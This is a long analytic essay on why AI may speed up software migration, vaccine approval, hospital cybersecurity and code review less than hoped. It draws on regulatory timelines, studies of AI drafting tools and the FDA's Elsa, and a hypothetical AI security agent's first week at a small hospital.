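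Switching over too quickly can be disastrous. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved about five million customers from its former owner's systems to a new platform in a single weekend. The data arrived intact, but the platform immediately began to fail, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. Service didn't return to normal until December, and regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million. Better AI testing might have revealed the faults beforehand, but TSB's experience gives other banks good reason to move in stages even when their tests look excellent.

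A government agency may move even more slowly, since it often needs a budget from the legislature and a public tender before it can hire anyone. If AI made translating and testing code much cheaper, an agency could replace a large system in small pieces and abandon any piece that failed, instead of committing to one enormous contract. To do this, it would have to change how it buys software.

### When new software needs new hardware

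Some equipment can't run a rewritten program. Its software may be on a chip that can't be overwritten, or its memory may be too small for a larger version. Some devices accept only software with the manufacturer's digital signature, and the manufacturer may have gone out of business. Arvinte and Cornelius add that a program that controls hardware directly can't be written entirely in safe Rust, and that the Rust compiler doesn't support some simple processors. AI might help engineers adapt the compiler to those processors, but it can't increase a device's memory.

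They also suggest protecting such programs with hardware, such as processors that label each piece of memory and stop a program from using the wrong one. An old device whose processor lacks this feature would need a new processor, which for an infusion pump usually means replacing the whole pump.

The pace then depends on how quickly owners replace equipment. If a hospital replaces a tenth of its pumps each year, a safer model that goes on sale today will take ten years to reach every ward. More money could shorten the wait, but a factory would still have to build the pumps, technicians test them, and nurses learn the controls. Even if AI helps design a safer pump within weeks, the hospital could still be using its last old pumps in 2036.

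## Preparing regulatory submissions for medical countermeasures

A hospital can install a software patch the day it is released, but the law requires trial evidence and a regulator's permission before the hospital can use a new vaccine. The vaccine's manufacturer has to present that evidence in thousands of pages of documents. Language models write quickly, so this paperwork is an obvious place for AI to save time.

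The table follows a vaccine from the laboratory to the people it protects.

| Step | What happens | Main limit | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Scientists design the vaccine and test it in cells and animals | Skilled work, then biological time | Design, choice of experiments, analysis |
| Manufacturing | A factory makes trial batches, then millions of doses, and tests them | Physical time | Planning production, spotting faulty batches |
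| Human trials | Researchers vaccinate volunteers, watch for side effects and count infections | Biological time | Choice of sites, recruitment, data handling |
| Writing the submission | Writers turn the results into reports | Skilled work | Most of the drafting and some of the checking |
| Review | The regulator examines the evidence and decides | Permission | Searching, summarising, repeating calculations |
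| Distribution | Carriers deliver the doses and health workers inject them | Physical time | Forecasts and delivery plans |
| Acceptance | People decide whether to take the vaccine | Willingness | Answering questions |

Designing the vaccine and writing the submission are the only steps whose speed depends mainly on skilled work. In the other steps, people mostly wait for manufacturing, immune responses, official decisions or someone's consent.

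In the United States, a company submits two main applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The first summarises the laboratory and animal results before any human trial, which can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. After the last trial, the company applies for approval and includes a clinical study report on each trial. Each report can run to 300 pages. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months if the drug has priority.

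### Drafting trial reports and applications

Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, a page advertising Anthropic's models, makes the boldest claim about trial reports. It says a tool built on those models cut the time that Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, takes to produce trial documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. It also quotes a Novo Nordisk director as saying that the tool cut the writing time for trial reports by 90%. The two figures can't measure the same thing, because going from ten weeks to ten minutes saves more than 99.9%. Ten minutes is presumably how long the software takes to produce a draft, which people then review and approve. The page also claims that review cycles have halved, but it gives no error rate, and both companies benefit from favourable publicity.

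Other companies' figures show how much human work remains. Merck (2025) reports that its system can write a first draft in as little as five minutes, but that a draft fully reviewed by people takes 80 hours, down from 180. Merck also claims half as many errors. In *Unlocking peak operational performance in clinical development with artificial intelligence*, the consultancy McKinsey puts the whole process at five to eight weeks instead of eight to 14. An executive at Yseop, which sells this kind of software, told Drug Discovery and Development that the typical saving in drafting a trial report is about 30%. The claimed gain therefore falls from several thousandfold to twofold or less when more of the work is measured. All these figures come from companies that use the tools, sell them or advise on them.

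Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, give much more detail, though they too have an interest in the result. They work for the drug company Takeda and for Weave, which sells the software they tested. They tested it on two applications for first human trials that Takeda had already written by hand and the FDA had cleared. For one, the software drafted summaries from 61 study reports (18,870 pages) in 3.7 hours. For the other, it drafted them from 58 reports (11,425 pages) in 2.6 hours. Takeda's writers estimated that each set would have taken about 100 hours by hand.

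An experienced regulatory writer then scored the drafts at 70% and 78%. They scored above 89% on accuracy but poorly on picking out what mattered, with 7% and 37% for emphasis in the summaries of poisoning and side effects in animals. The drafts were three to five times as long as an expert's, yet 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design. The software also reported links between dose and effect that did not exist.

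Eser and colleagues say they detected no critical regulatory errors, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. They list leaving out a mandatory analysis of the doses prepared for the animals as an example of a critical error, and they report that the drafts left it out every time. Another of their examples is misattributing the highest dose that caused no harm, and the drafts assigned such doses to test-tube experiments, which involved no animals and so could not establish such a dose.

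The software ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations behind the best models, so a version built on a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the study timed only the first drafts, not the corrections, and nobody submitted the drafts to the FDA.

Even a flawless drafting tool would save little calendar time. The 100 hours of drafting is two and a half weeks of work for one writer. Eser and colleagues cite an estimate of about 24 months from preclinical research to the first human trial, so eliminating those hours would save about 2%. The saving could matter more when results from the last animal study arrive late and everyone is waiting for the summary.

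Independent tests of these tools are scarce. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro examined a tool for writing trial reports at Merck, which is called MSD outside North America. Resaro had only one report, from a public trial, and couldn't see the original data, so it reconstructed the tool's inputs from the finished report. This method could show where the text contradicted a table, but not whether the table itself was wrong. The case study gives no error rate. Getting permission to use the data took about two of the roughly four weeks of work.

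Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) tested AI on simpler documents, plain-language summaries of medical research. The AI summaries were largely indistinguishable from human ones, but only after the researchers found and corrected wrong numbers. They say studies still need to measure whether the method saves time overall.

Numbers are a particular worry in a submission because the same result may appear in dozens of tables. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, conclude that language models can help interpret the wording of tables and find passages in long documents but can't reliably replace programmed checks of the statistics. All three work for drug companies that have to run such checks. Judging the prose is even harder because regulatory writing has no standard measure of quality, as ACRP's *Measuring Quality in the Age of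 AI* (2026) points out.

### AI inside the FDA

Regulators can use AI to review submissions faster. The FDA launched an internal assistant called Elsa on 2 June 2025, four weeks early (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool 'Elsa' ahead of schedule*). Staff can use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and review trial plans. MDLinx's *The FDA rolled out a new AI tool* repeats an early example from the agency, in which a reviewer finished a three-day task in six minutes.

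Some of the reviewer's colleagues had worse experiences. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that three employees told CNN Elsa had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones. One said that anything staff didn't have time to double-check was unreliable. Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* adds that three of the six current and former employees CNN interviewed had found Elsa helpful, for instance with meeting notes. According to The Decoder, Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, accepted that Elsa could make things up, like other language models.

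In May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 data systems, so staff no longer have to find and upload each document themselves (FDA, 2026). The agency says that human experts verify Elsa's output. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, thinks the new setup could shorten reviews, but warns that one retrieval error could now spread through several stages of a review, and that the time spent catching such errors could cancel out the time saved.

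According to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, FDA officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information for a review. If Elsa did all of that instantly and correctly, reviewers would need about half as many hours, which they would still spend on judgement. The officials also reported 98% accuracy for an AI tool that removes confidential material from documents before release, but that is much easier than judging whether a vaccine works.

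The FDA appears to have published no measurement of Elsa's effect on total review times, and no error rate for its use in reviews. That effect would be hard to separate from other changes at the agency. The government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some of them. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies by November 2026 and that the shortage was affecting drug companies. Walsh and the commissioner who promoted Elsa have both left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) says their departures have raised doubts about who is in charge of the agency's AI plans. The FDA has since created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*.

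Companies' use of AI could also add to the reviewers' work. If writers submit drafts three to five times as long as necessary, or companies submit more applications because each one costs less to write, the FDA may develop a backlog like the one in open-source projects.

### Where the time went for Moderna's COVID vaccine

In 2020, the vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took 340 days to go from final design to emergency authorisation.

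| Stage | Dates | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From design to first volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | 19% |
| From first volunteer to start of the final trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 39% |
| From start of the final trial to application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 | 37% |
| Review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | 5% |

If the FDA had decided instantly, the vaccine would have arrived after 322 days instead of 340, about 5% sooner. Faster design would have saved even less time, because the scientists settled the sequence two days after Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome. They could move that fast because researchers had already learned from MERS, a related virus, how to hold the crucial protein in the right shape. AI might help scientists do the same groundwork for other families of viruses before an outbreak. That could save far more time than better drafting,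 though a timeline that starts with the design wouldn't show the saving.

Moderna finished the first trial batch on 7 February, 25 days after settling the design, and then had to test it before volunteers could receive it. Clinical trials followed. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 continues this in hundreds, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease, with thousands of participants. Companies usually wait for the results of one phase before they pay for the next. Moderna began phase 2 in late May, while researchers were still following the phase 1 volunteers. It started phase 3 less than two weeks after researchers published the first phase 1 results.

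Moderna also manufactured at risk, making doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked. If phase 3 had failed, it would have had to throw them away. The US government carried much of this risk by committing nearly $1 billion to development and $1.5 billion to the first 100 million doses. When authorisation came, about 5.9 million doses were ready to send out in the first week.

AI could make this approach cheaper by predicting failures. If a government pays $1 billion for doses of a vaccine that has a 50% chance of failing, it wastes $500 million on average. If better design and testing cut the chance of failure to 20%, the average waste falls to $200 million, and more governments might agree to pay. They would still have to commit the money before the results came in.

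After authorisation, it took another four months, until 18 April 2021, for half of US adults to receive a first dose of any COVID vaccine. Supply was the main limit in the early months, and willingness mattered more later. By May 2023 about 70% of Americans had completed their first course, and most of the others had long been able to get one.

### Whether AI could shorten the trials

The trials took 259 of Moderna's 340 days, so a large time saving would have to come from them. Amodei suggests that two months would have been enough for the COVID vaccines. That looks very demanding, since the first volunteer in Moderna's trials received a dose on day 63.

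Part of the wait is for immunity to develop. Moderna's volunteers had their second injection four weeks after the first, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second, so no case could count until six weeks after a volunteer joined.

The researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. Half the volunteers received a placebo, an injection with no vaccine in it, and the test was whether more of them caught COVID. If each group has N people, a fraction r of unvaccinated people fall ill each week, and the vaccine prevents a share e of cases, the trial can expect this many cases a week:

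cases per week = N × r + N × r × (1 − e)

Moderna's vaccine trial had about 15,000 people in each group. If one unvaccinated person in 1,000 falls ill each week, which is close to the actual rate in the placebo group, and the vaccine prevents 90% of cases, the two groups would average 16.5 cases a week between them. Moderna had planned its main analysis for 151 cases, which would take about nine weeks to reach. If the disease were ten times rarer, reaching that number would take nearly two years, unless the company recruited ten times as many people.

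A more effective vaccine shortens this part of the wait, as Amodei argues. Suppose only one of the first 20 cases is in the vaccinated group. If the vaccine did nothing, the chance of so few cases in that group would be about one in 50,000. Those 20 cases would therefore be convincing evidence that it works, and they would take little more than a week to appear.

But the search for side effects would then determine how soon a company could apply. The FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers to have been followed for two months after their last dose, however well the vaccine worked. Moderna announced its first strong result on 16 November, when typical follow-up was about seven weeks, and applied two weeks later.

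Detecting rarer side effects takes more people as well as more time. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could be as high as one in 5,000, by the same 3/n rule as for the bank's payments. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, was identified as a side effect of mRNA vaccines only after millions of people had received them. In early US data, there were about 40 cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29. An AI system that monitored health records might have detected the problem sooner, but only once enough people had taken the vaccine.

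The evidence that AI already produces better drug candidates is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found success rates of 80–90% in phase 1, well above the historical average. In phase 2, where drugs first have to show that they work, the rate was about 40%, close to the historical average. The sample was small, predates today's models, and is more informative about ordinary drugs than about vaccines.

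Faster recruitment could help more than faster review. Moderna took until 22 October to enrol all 30,000 volunteers. If they had all joined on 27 July, they would have been two months past their second dose by 24 October, about five weeks before Moderna applied. The real saving would be smaller because clinics could not inject 30,000 people in a day, and enough volunteers would also have had to fall ill by then. AI can already help to match people with trials. NIH researchers reported in 2024 that their tool TrialGPT cut the time clinicians spent on screening by about 43%. Such matching is most useful for trials with complicated entry rules, such as those for cancer drugs. For a vaccine trial that takes most adults, a good forecast of where the next outbreak will be may help more.

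Trials can also lose time before they begin. An opinion article, BioSpace's *For PDUFA VIII, the most valuable incentive may be time*, argues that faster FDA clearance of a trial does little good if the company then has to wait for ethics boards, contracts and hospitals to get ready. Operation Trialblazer, a US government programme, is meant to speed up these steps, but Bilodeau's *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (2026) questions whether it goes far enough. AI could draft the contracts and ethics applications overnight, but a hospital's lawyers and ethics board would still have to agree to them.

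The most ambitious idea is to replace some trial volunteers with simulations. A "digital twin" is a model's prediction of how a particular patient would have fared without treatment. These predictions let researchers get a clear result from a smaller placebo group, and the European Medicines Agency accepted one method of this kind for certain trials in 2022. The predictions depend on records of many similar patients, which barely exist in the first months of a new disease. A model also can't reliably predict how many people will catch the disease.

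No one can yet reliably predict from laboratory results how well a vaccine will protect people. The German company CureVac developed an mRNA vaccine against the same virus as Moderna's, using the same general technology. CureVac's vaccine prevented only 48% of cases in phase 3, compared with 94% for Moderna's, partly because it faced newer variants, so a regulator who had relied on the similarity would have greatly overestimated its protection.

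Regulators accept shortcuts once they know enough about a type of vaccine. In August 2022 the FDA authorised COVID boosters for new variants without waiting for human trials of the exact formulas. It relied on tests in mice, human results for a similar booster and the record of the original vaccine. Better models could make this reasonable in more cases, but the FDA would have to decide when to trust them.

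### How the law decides what evidence is enough

Emergency authorisation shows how much time such a decision can save. Once the US health secretary has declared that the circumstances justify it, the FDA can allow people to use an unapproved product. It must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, the known and potential benefits must outweigh the risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. Full approval requires considerably more evidence, including more about manufacturing. Moderna's vaccine received full approval on 31 January 2022, over 13 months after its emergency authorisation. The emergency route may not have saved all of those months, since Moderna might have applied for full approval sooner without it, but it surely saved more than 18 days.

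For COVID vaccines, the FDA asked for more than the legal minimum. It wanted a phase 3 trial in which the vaccine prevented at least half of cases, as well as the two months of follow-up. Russia, by contrast, registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, before phase 3 had begun. If the FDA had authorised Moderna's vaccine on the day its phase 3 trial started, people could have had it 144 days earlier, but without knowing whether it worked. Instant review would have saved only an eighth of that time.

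In March 2020 the FDA authorised, on thin evidence, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with COVID. It withdrew the authorisation in June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work and could harm the heart.

For some threats, researchers can't run a phase 3 trial. They can't ethically expose volunteers to smallpox or inhaled anthrax, natural cases of inhaled anthrax are too rare to study, and smallpox no longer occurs naturally. Since 2002, US rules have allowed the FDA to approve drugs and vaccines for such threats on evidence from animals. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the disease causes harm and how the product prevents it. The product must usually work in more than one species that is likely to respond as humans do, and it must improve an outcome that matters, such as survival. The data must also allow researchers to choose an effective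 human dose. The company still has to test safety in people.

This "animal rule" removes the wait for infections, but approval is still not quick, because animals take time to fall ill and recover or die, and the studies often need high-security laboratories with limited space. AI could help researchers choose the species and work out the human dose. Regulators could in principle write a similar rule for simulations, but they would first have to specify what a simulation must show, as they did for animal studies.

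The history of the smallpox drug tecovirimat is a reason to be careful. The FDA approved it under the animal rule in 2018, after it had protected monkeys and rabbits from related viruses and 359 healthy volunteers had taken it safely. Researchers later tested it in the Democratic Republic of Congo on people with mpox, a disease caused by one of those viruses. In 2024 they reported that it had not made the patients' sores heal faster. Tecovirimat may still work against smallpox, particularly if patients take it early, but its success in animals poorly predicted its effect in people with mpox.

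## AI agents as additional security staff

Small hospitals often install security patches late because nobody has the time or training to do it. A hospital could buy a separate AI tool for each task, but someone would have to choose, set up and learn to use every one. Some forecasters expect a simpler approach, in which the hospital takes on an AI agent much as it would a remote employee.

### The case for drop-in workers

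Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, set out this idea in the essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected chatbots to become something like drop-in workers once they could read enough at once to learn a job from a firm's files, think for longer about hard problems, and use a computer as people do.

Aschenbrenner's wider forecast depends mostly on AI companies using such agents for their own research, so it could come true even if no hospital ever used one to make its pumps safer.

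Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that slow adoption is a sign that AI lacks the necessary abilities, a point he later put to Amodei. He adds that hiring people is risky because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive, whereas a firm that has tested one copy of an agent can start an identical one. Patel also quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and experienced immigrants fit into a new economy immediately. Byrnes expects human-level AI to be able to do what they do.

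Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next small task would need another round of training. A person learns such tasks from a few corrections. Patel thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn at work as well as people do.

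### What a new worker needs from an employer

A common reply draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's point about unwritten knowledge. For instance, only the hospital's technician may know that the server behind the pumps must restart before the pharmacy's computer. This reply conflicts with Patel's argument less than it seems to, since he also thinks people underrate how much company-specific skill most jobs require. He attributes the difficulty of learning that skill to a defect in the models, while his critics attribute it to the nature of firms. Either way, the barrier should shrink if agents get better at asking colleagues questions and remembering the answers, though somebody still has to know the answers and take the time to give them.

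Responsibility and negotiation are harder to explain as abilities that agents lack. A security manager has to persuade a ward to give up its pumps for an hour and answer for the result if something goes wrong. An agent might write a better request than the manager would. But the head nurse may want a promise of spare pumps from someone who can keep it, and an agent that learned faster would still have no budget to provide them.

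The comparison with immigrants supports both sides. Many immigrants start work within weeks of arriving, partly because contracts, references and employment law already exist for people. But even a skilled, experienced surgeon who moves abroad usually needs a new licence before operating on anyone.

An agent also needs accounts, a supervisor and a task. The instruction "Make the hospital secure" is too vague, because somebody must first decide which services the agent may interrupt, for how long, and which risks are worth paying to reduce. A large company can pair the agent with an experienced analyst who makes these choices and notices bad suggestions. A hospital with no security team wants an agent because it lacks such an analyst, so it has no expert to supervise the agent.

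*Integrating AI Agents into Companies* (Vernon, 2024) adds that AI needs a different working environment from people for its speed to be useful. With the right context, a model may finish a day's project in minutes, but it then has to wait if colleagues don't answer their email until the next morning. A firm may therefore be able to put an agent into an existing job without reorganising, but only if the firm accepts roughly the pace of the person who had the job before.

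### A first week at a small hospital

A hypothetical hospital has 300 office computers, 80 infusion pumps and one technician, who looks after everything from printers to passwords. An outside firm runs the network. An AI security agent would need several kinds of access, and different people control them.

| Access | What the agent could do with it | Who has to grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Read equipment records and logs | List machines, match them to known flaws, look for intruders | The technician and the outside firm |
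| Send messages | Question staff, chase suppliers | The hospital's manager |
| Change office computers | Install patches, restart machines, undo mistakes | The technician |
| Lock user accounts | Shut out an intruder | The manager and senior doctors |
| Change clinical systems | Patch the server that sends dose limits to the pumps | The manager, the pharmacy and the manufacturer |

On Monday the technician spends two hours creating accounts. By the afternoon, the agent has compared the hospital's records with the machines that respond on the network and found 12 unrecorded machines. It checks every machine's software against CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, then sets aside the flaws in features the hospital has switched off. Nobody at the hospital has ever had time to do this. However, the outside firm holds the passwords to the firewall, which controls traffic in and out of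 the hospital, and its contract gives it two working days to handle each request.

On Tuesday the agent proposes patches for the office computers. The technician approves a trial on ten machines, nothing breaks, and the agent updates the rest overnight, except for 14 laptops that staff have taken home or switched off.

On Wednesday the agent gets access to the firewall and finds that one of the unlisted machines exchanges data with the ventilation system. No document mentions the machine. The agent writes to everyone who might know more, and a porter remembers the contractor who installed it. Restarting the machine before the contractor replies would be reckless.

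On Thursday the agent starts work on the server that sends dose limits to the pumps. Within an hour it has prepared a patch, a test plan and a way to undo the change. The manufacturer has not yet tested the patch with its pumps. The pharmacy wants the patch installed on a weekend, and the manager wants a technician on site in case the pumps lose their limits. The earliest date that suits everyone is three weeks away.

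At 2 a.m. on Friday, someone logs in to a doctor's account from abroad. The agent could lock the account in seconds, but if the doctor is really travelling and on call, locking it could cut off access to a patient's records. The agent isn't allowed to take that risk, so it phones the technician, who wakes up, fails to reach the doctor and locks the account 40 minutes later.

A more capable agent might have identified the ventilation machine from its traffic without asking a porter, but it could not have brought the manufacturer's tests forward by itself. The hospital can remove Friday's delay without better AI by deciding in advance which accounts the agent may lock. The hospital may hesitate, because an attacker who gains control of the agent could use it to lock accounts and change hundreds of computers.

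At a small water utility, the agent would probably do just as well with the office computers. But if the utility sensibly keeps its pump controllers on a network with no outside connection, the agent can't reach them. An employee, who may also be the one keeping the water running, has to carry each update to the site.

### The organisations that need agents most

A hospital with no security staff probably gains more from one capable agent than a bank with a security team of 50, but the hospital may also find the agent harder to adopt. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old systems, employ few security staff and are slow to patch. It cites a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff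 any security training in the past year.

Neglect of this kind could make financial sense while attackers were scarce. Skilled people had to choose each target, break in and sort through what they stole, so they mostly ignored organisations that weren't worth the effort. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheap enough that these organisations become worth targeting. Many would then try to hire security staff at the same time, when there are already too few. Agents could help a great deal with this shortage, because a supplier can make many copies of a good one.

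But Murphy and Stone doubt that AI defences will protect these organisations soon. Each organisation has different equipment, so a network monitoring tool needs adapting to each one. Running the tool continuously costs money, and someone has to manage the project. Murphy and Stone wrote in August 2025, and today's agents could do more of the adapting themselves, but they would still need the kind of access and answers that the agent in the hypothetical hospital had to wait for.

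The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, shows why extra skill may not be enough. In March, Equifax learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a component for building web applications. Within days, its staff patched the systems they knew about, but they missed one application on an old system. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice until the end of July.

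Murphy and Stone think an AI system that kept an inventory would probably have revealed the forgotten application. Equifax relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Auditors had told the company years earlier to build an accurate inventory and automate its patching, but it had finished neither job. Two executives split the responsibility, and their departments communicated badly. An AI agent could have written the same recommendations in an afternoon, but managers could still have ignored them.

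For this reason Murphy and Stone want each organisation to give one senior person the authority to approve security changes and, in rare cases, to overrule other priorities. That would help an agent as much as a human employee. They also suggest that governments pay for security services at organisations that can't afford their own. A supplier could then run agents for hundreds of hospitals, with experienced analysts supervising them. Each hospital would need a contract and a contact person instead of a security team.

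### Where the work went when programmers got agents

Programmers took up AI agents early, and two large studies of their work show what happens to the people who handle that work at later stages. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so this is close to a best case.

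By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI didn't cause all of this increase, because other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

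Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, but had nearly doubled after nine months. This looks more like people learning to use a tool than like hiring an employee who is useful from the first week. But the models were improving over the same months, and the study can't separate the two effects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which is discouraging for hospitals with many legacy systems.

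Reviewers then had more work to do. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. If the human share applies to the same months as the volume, about as many pull requests went without human review as the company had produced in total in early 2025. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved most of the others they reviewed.

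Quality did not drop suddenly. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these checks could miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company got around its bottleneck by deciding that people would check less. That may be reasonable for a customer-service product whose owner can undo a change in minutes, but much less so for a pump server.

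Open-source AI projects show a weaker version of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, but the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. That gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, so a few prolific contributors probably explain it. Among the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

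*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work further, to released software. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more sets of code changes, worked on 50% more projects and made 30% more releases.

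The explanation that Demirer and colleagues propose is a stricter relative of Amdahl's law. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage, such as writing code, by A, while people put the same effort into the next stage. The next stage's output then rises by this factor:

gain = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage produces 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for scarce human effort. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for review. For example, if θ is 0.5, 2.8 times as much code raises the next stage's output by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, compared with 100% under Amdahl's law.

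Release counts may exaggerate the loss, since a developer who releases once a month can put more into each release without releasing more often. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Some of those apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them.

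The two studies complement each other. Demirer and colleagues follow output from the first line of code to the finished product across many projects, but they infer the human bottleneck rather than observe it, and they do not cover software that firms write for internal use. The study by He and colleagues observed reviewers' load growing, but only at one unusually enthusiastic company, and it did not measure what reached customers. Neither study randomly assigned developers to use AI, so the people who gained most may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see.

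### How much checking a security agent creates

A security agent's value to a small hospital depends heavily on its error rate and on how long people take to check its work. Suppose the hospital's monitoring software raises 2,000 alerts a week, of which four are real attacks, and a person needs 15 minutes to investigate each alert. Checking them all would take 500 hours a week, the work of more than 12 full-time staff. Now suppose an agent sorts the alerts first and passes nine in ten real attacks and 2% of the harmless alerts to a technician. The technician then has about 44 alerts to investigate, which takes 11 hours.

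A better agent that wrongly passes on only 0.2% of harmless alerts would cut the technician's work to about two hours a week. Almost no skilled work would remain, as people who believe AI agents can serve as drop-in workers would expect.

The hospital would find it much harder to establish that the agent is that good. If the agent dismisses a real attack, nobody has any extra work to do until the damage appears. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 dismissed alerts is a real attack, the technician would have to investigate 3,000 of them and find no real attacks, which would take 750 hours. A supplier that served 100 similar hospitals could divide that work among them, at seven and a half hours each, or could test the agent with less work by planting fake attacks. Neither method would fully establish how the agent handles one hospital's unusual equipment. A useful field study of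 security agents would therefore report missed attacks and the hours spent on checking, as well as the number of alerts the agents closed.

### Whether agents have passed Patel's test

Patel claims that AI agents with human-like ability will spread rapidly. Slow adoption of today's agents would refute this only if they already had that ability, and the evidence suggests that in security they don't. In the April 2026 tests, defending agents still made basic mistakes on live systems. Programming offers some support for the claim. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests within a year of the target, but developers used the agents as tools and still directed the work themselves.

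Revenue does not settle the matter either. Patel reasons that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on human-level AI, and he estimated that AI companies' revenue was about 10,000 times too low for that. Anthropic's revenue rose roughly tenfold to $9–10 billion in 2025, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Improving models could explain that growth, but so could slow customers catching up with models they already had.

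The claim could become true by definition. Patel argues that because AI companies are not earning trillions, his earlier definition of human-level AI must have been too narrow, and he expects to revise it again. If every delay counts as proof of a missing ability, no delay could show that something else was responsible. A fair test would measure ability separately from adoption, for example by giving an agent and a newly hired security officer the same access to identical replicas of a hospital's network and comparing their work. If the agent did as well, researchers could offer it to real hospitals and see whether it started useful work sooner than a human recruit.

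I would expect a good agent to win that comparison, because hospitals can take months to fill a post.

Even then, the human recruit would have had to wait three weeks to patch the pump server, just as the agent did. Equifax had a security executive and a staffed IT department, and it still left the flaw unpatched. If Patel is right, agents will spread faster than new employees do, but hospitals that use them will still have to give them the authority to act.

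## Authority, liability and trust

An AI agent can't answer for a mistake, however good its judgement, because it has no licence to lose and no money to pay compensation. Similarly, a medical student may know exactly which drug a patient needs, but the pharmacy won't dispense it until a licensed prescriber signs for it and takes responsibility for any mistake.

### Why a security officer may prefer to wait

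Suppose a vendor releases a patch for a server that a US federal agency uses to process benefit claims. Technicians test the patch and ask to install it. An information system security officer, who handles the server's day-to-day security, reviews what the change might affect and approves it. An authorising official, a senior manager above that officer, has formally accepted the risk of running the system. Under the standards agency NIST's framework for federal systems, this official can delegate the analysis but must personally decide whether to accept the risk. If the patch has to wait, staff add the flaw to a list of known weaknesses, with a target date for fixing it.

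Installing a defence and waiting are both risky, but someone has to approve the installation, while delaying it may only require moving it to a later date on the list.

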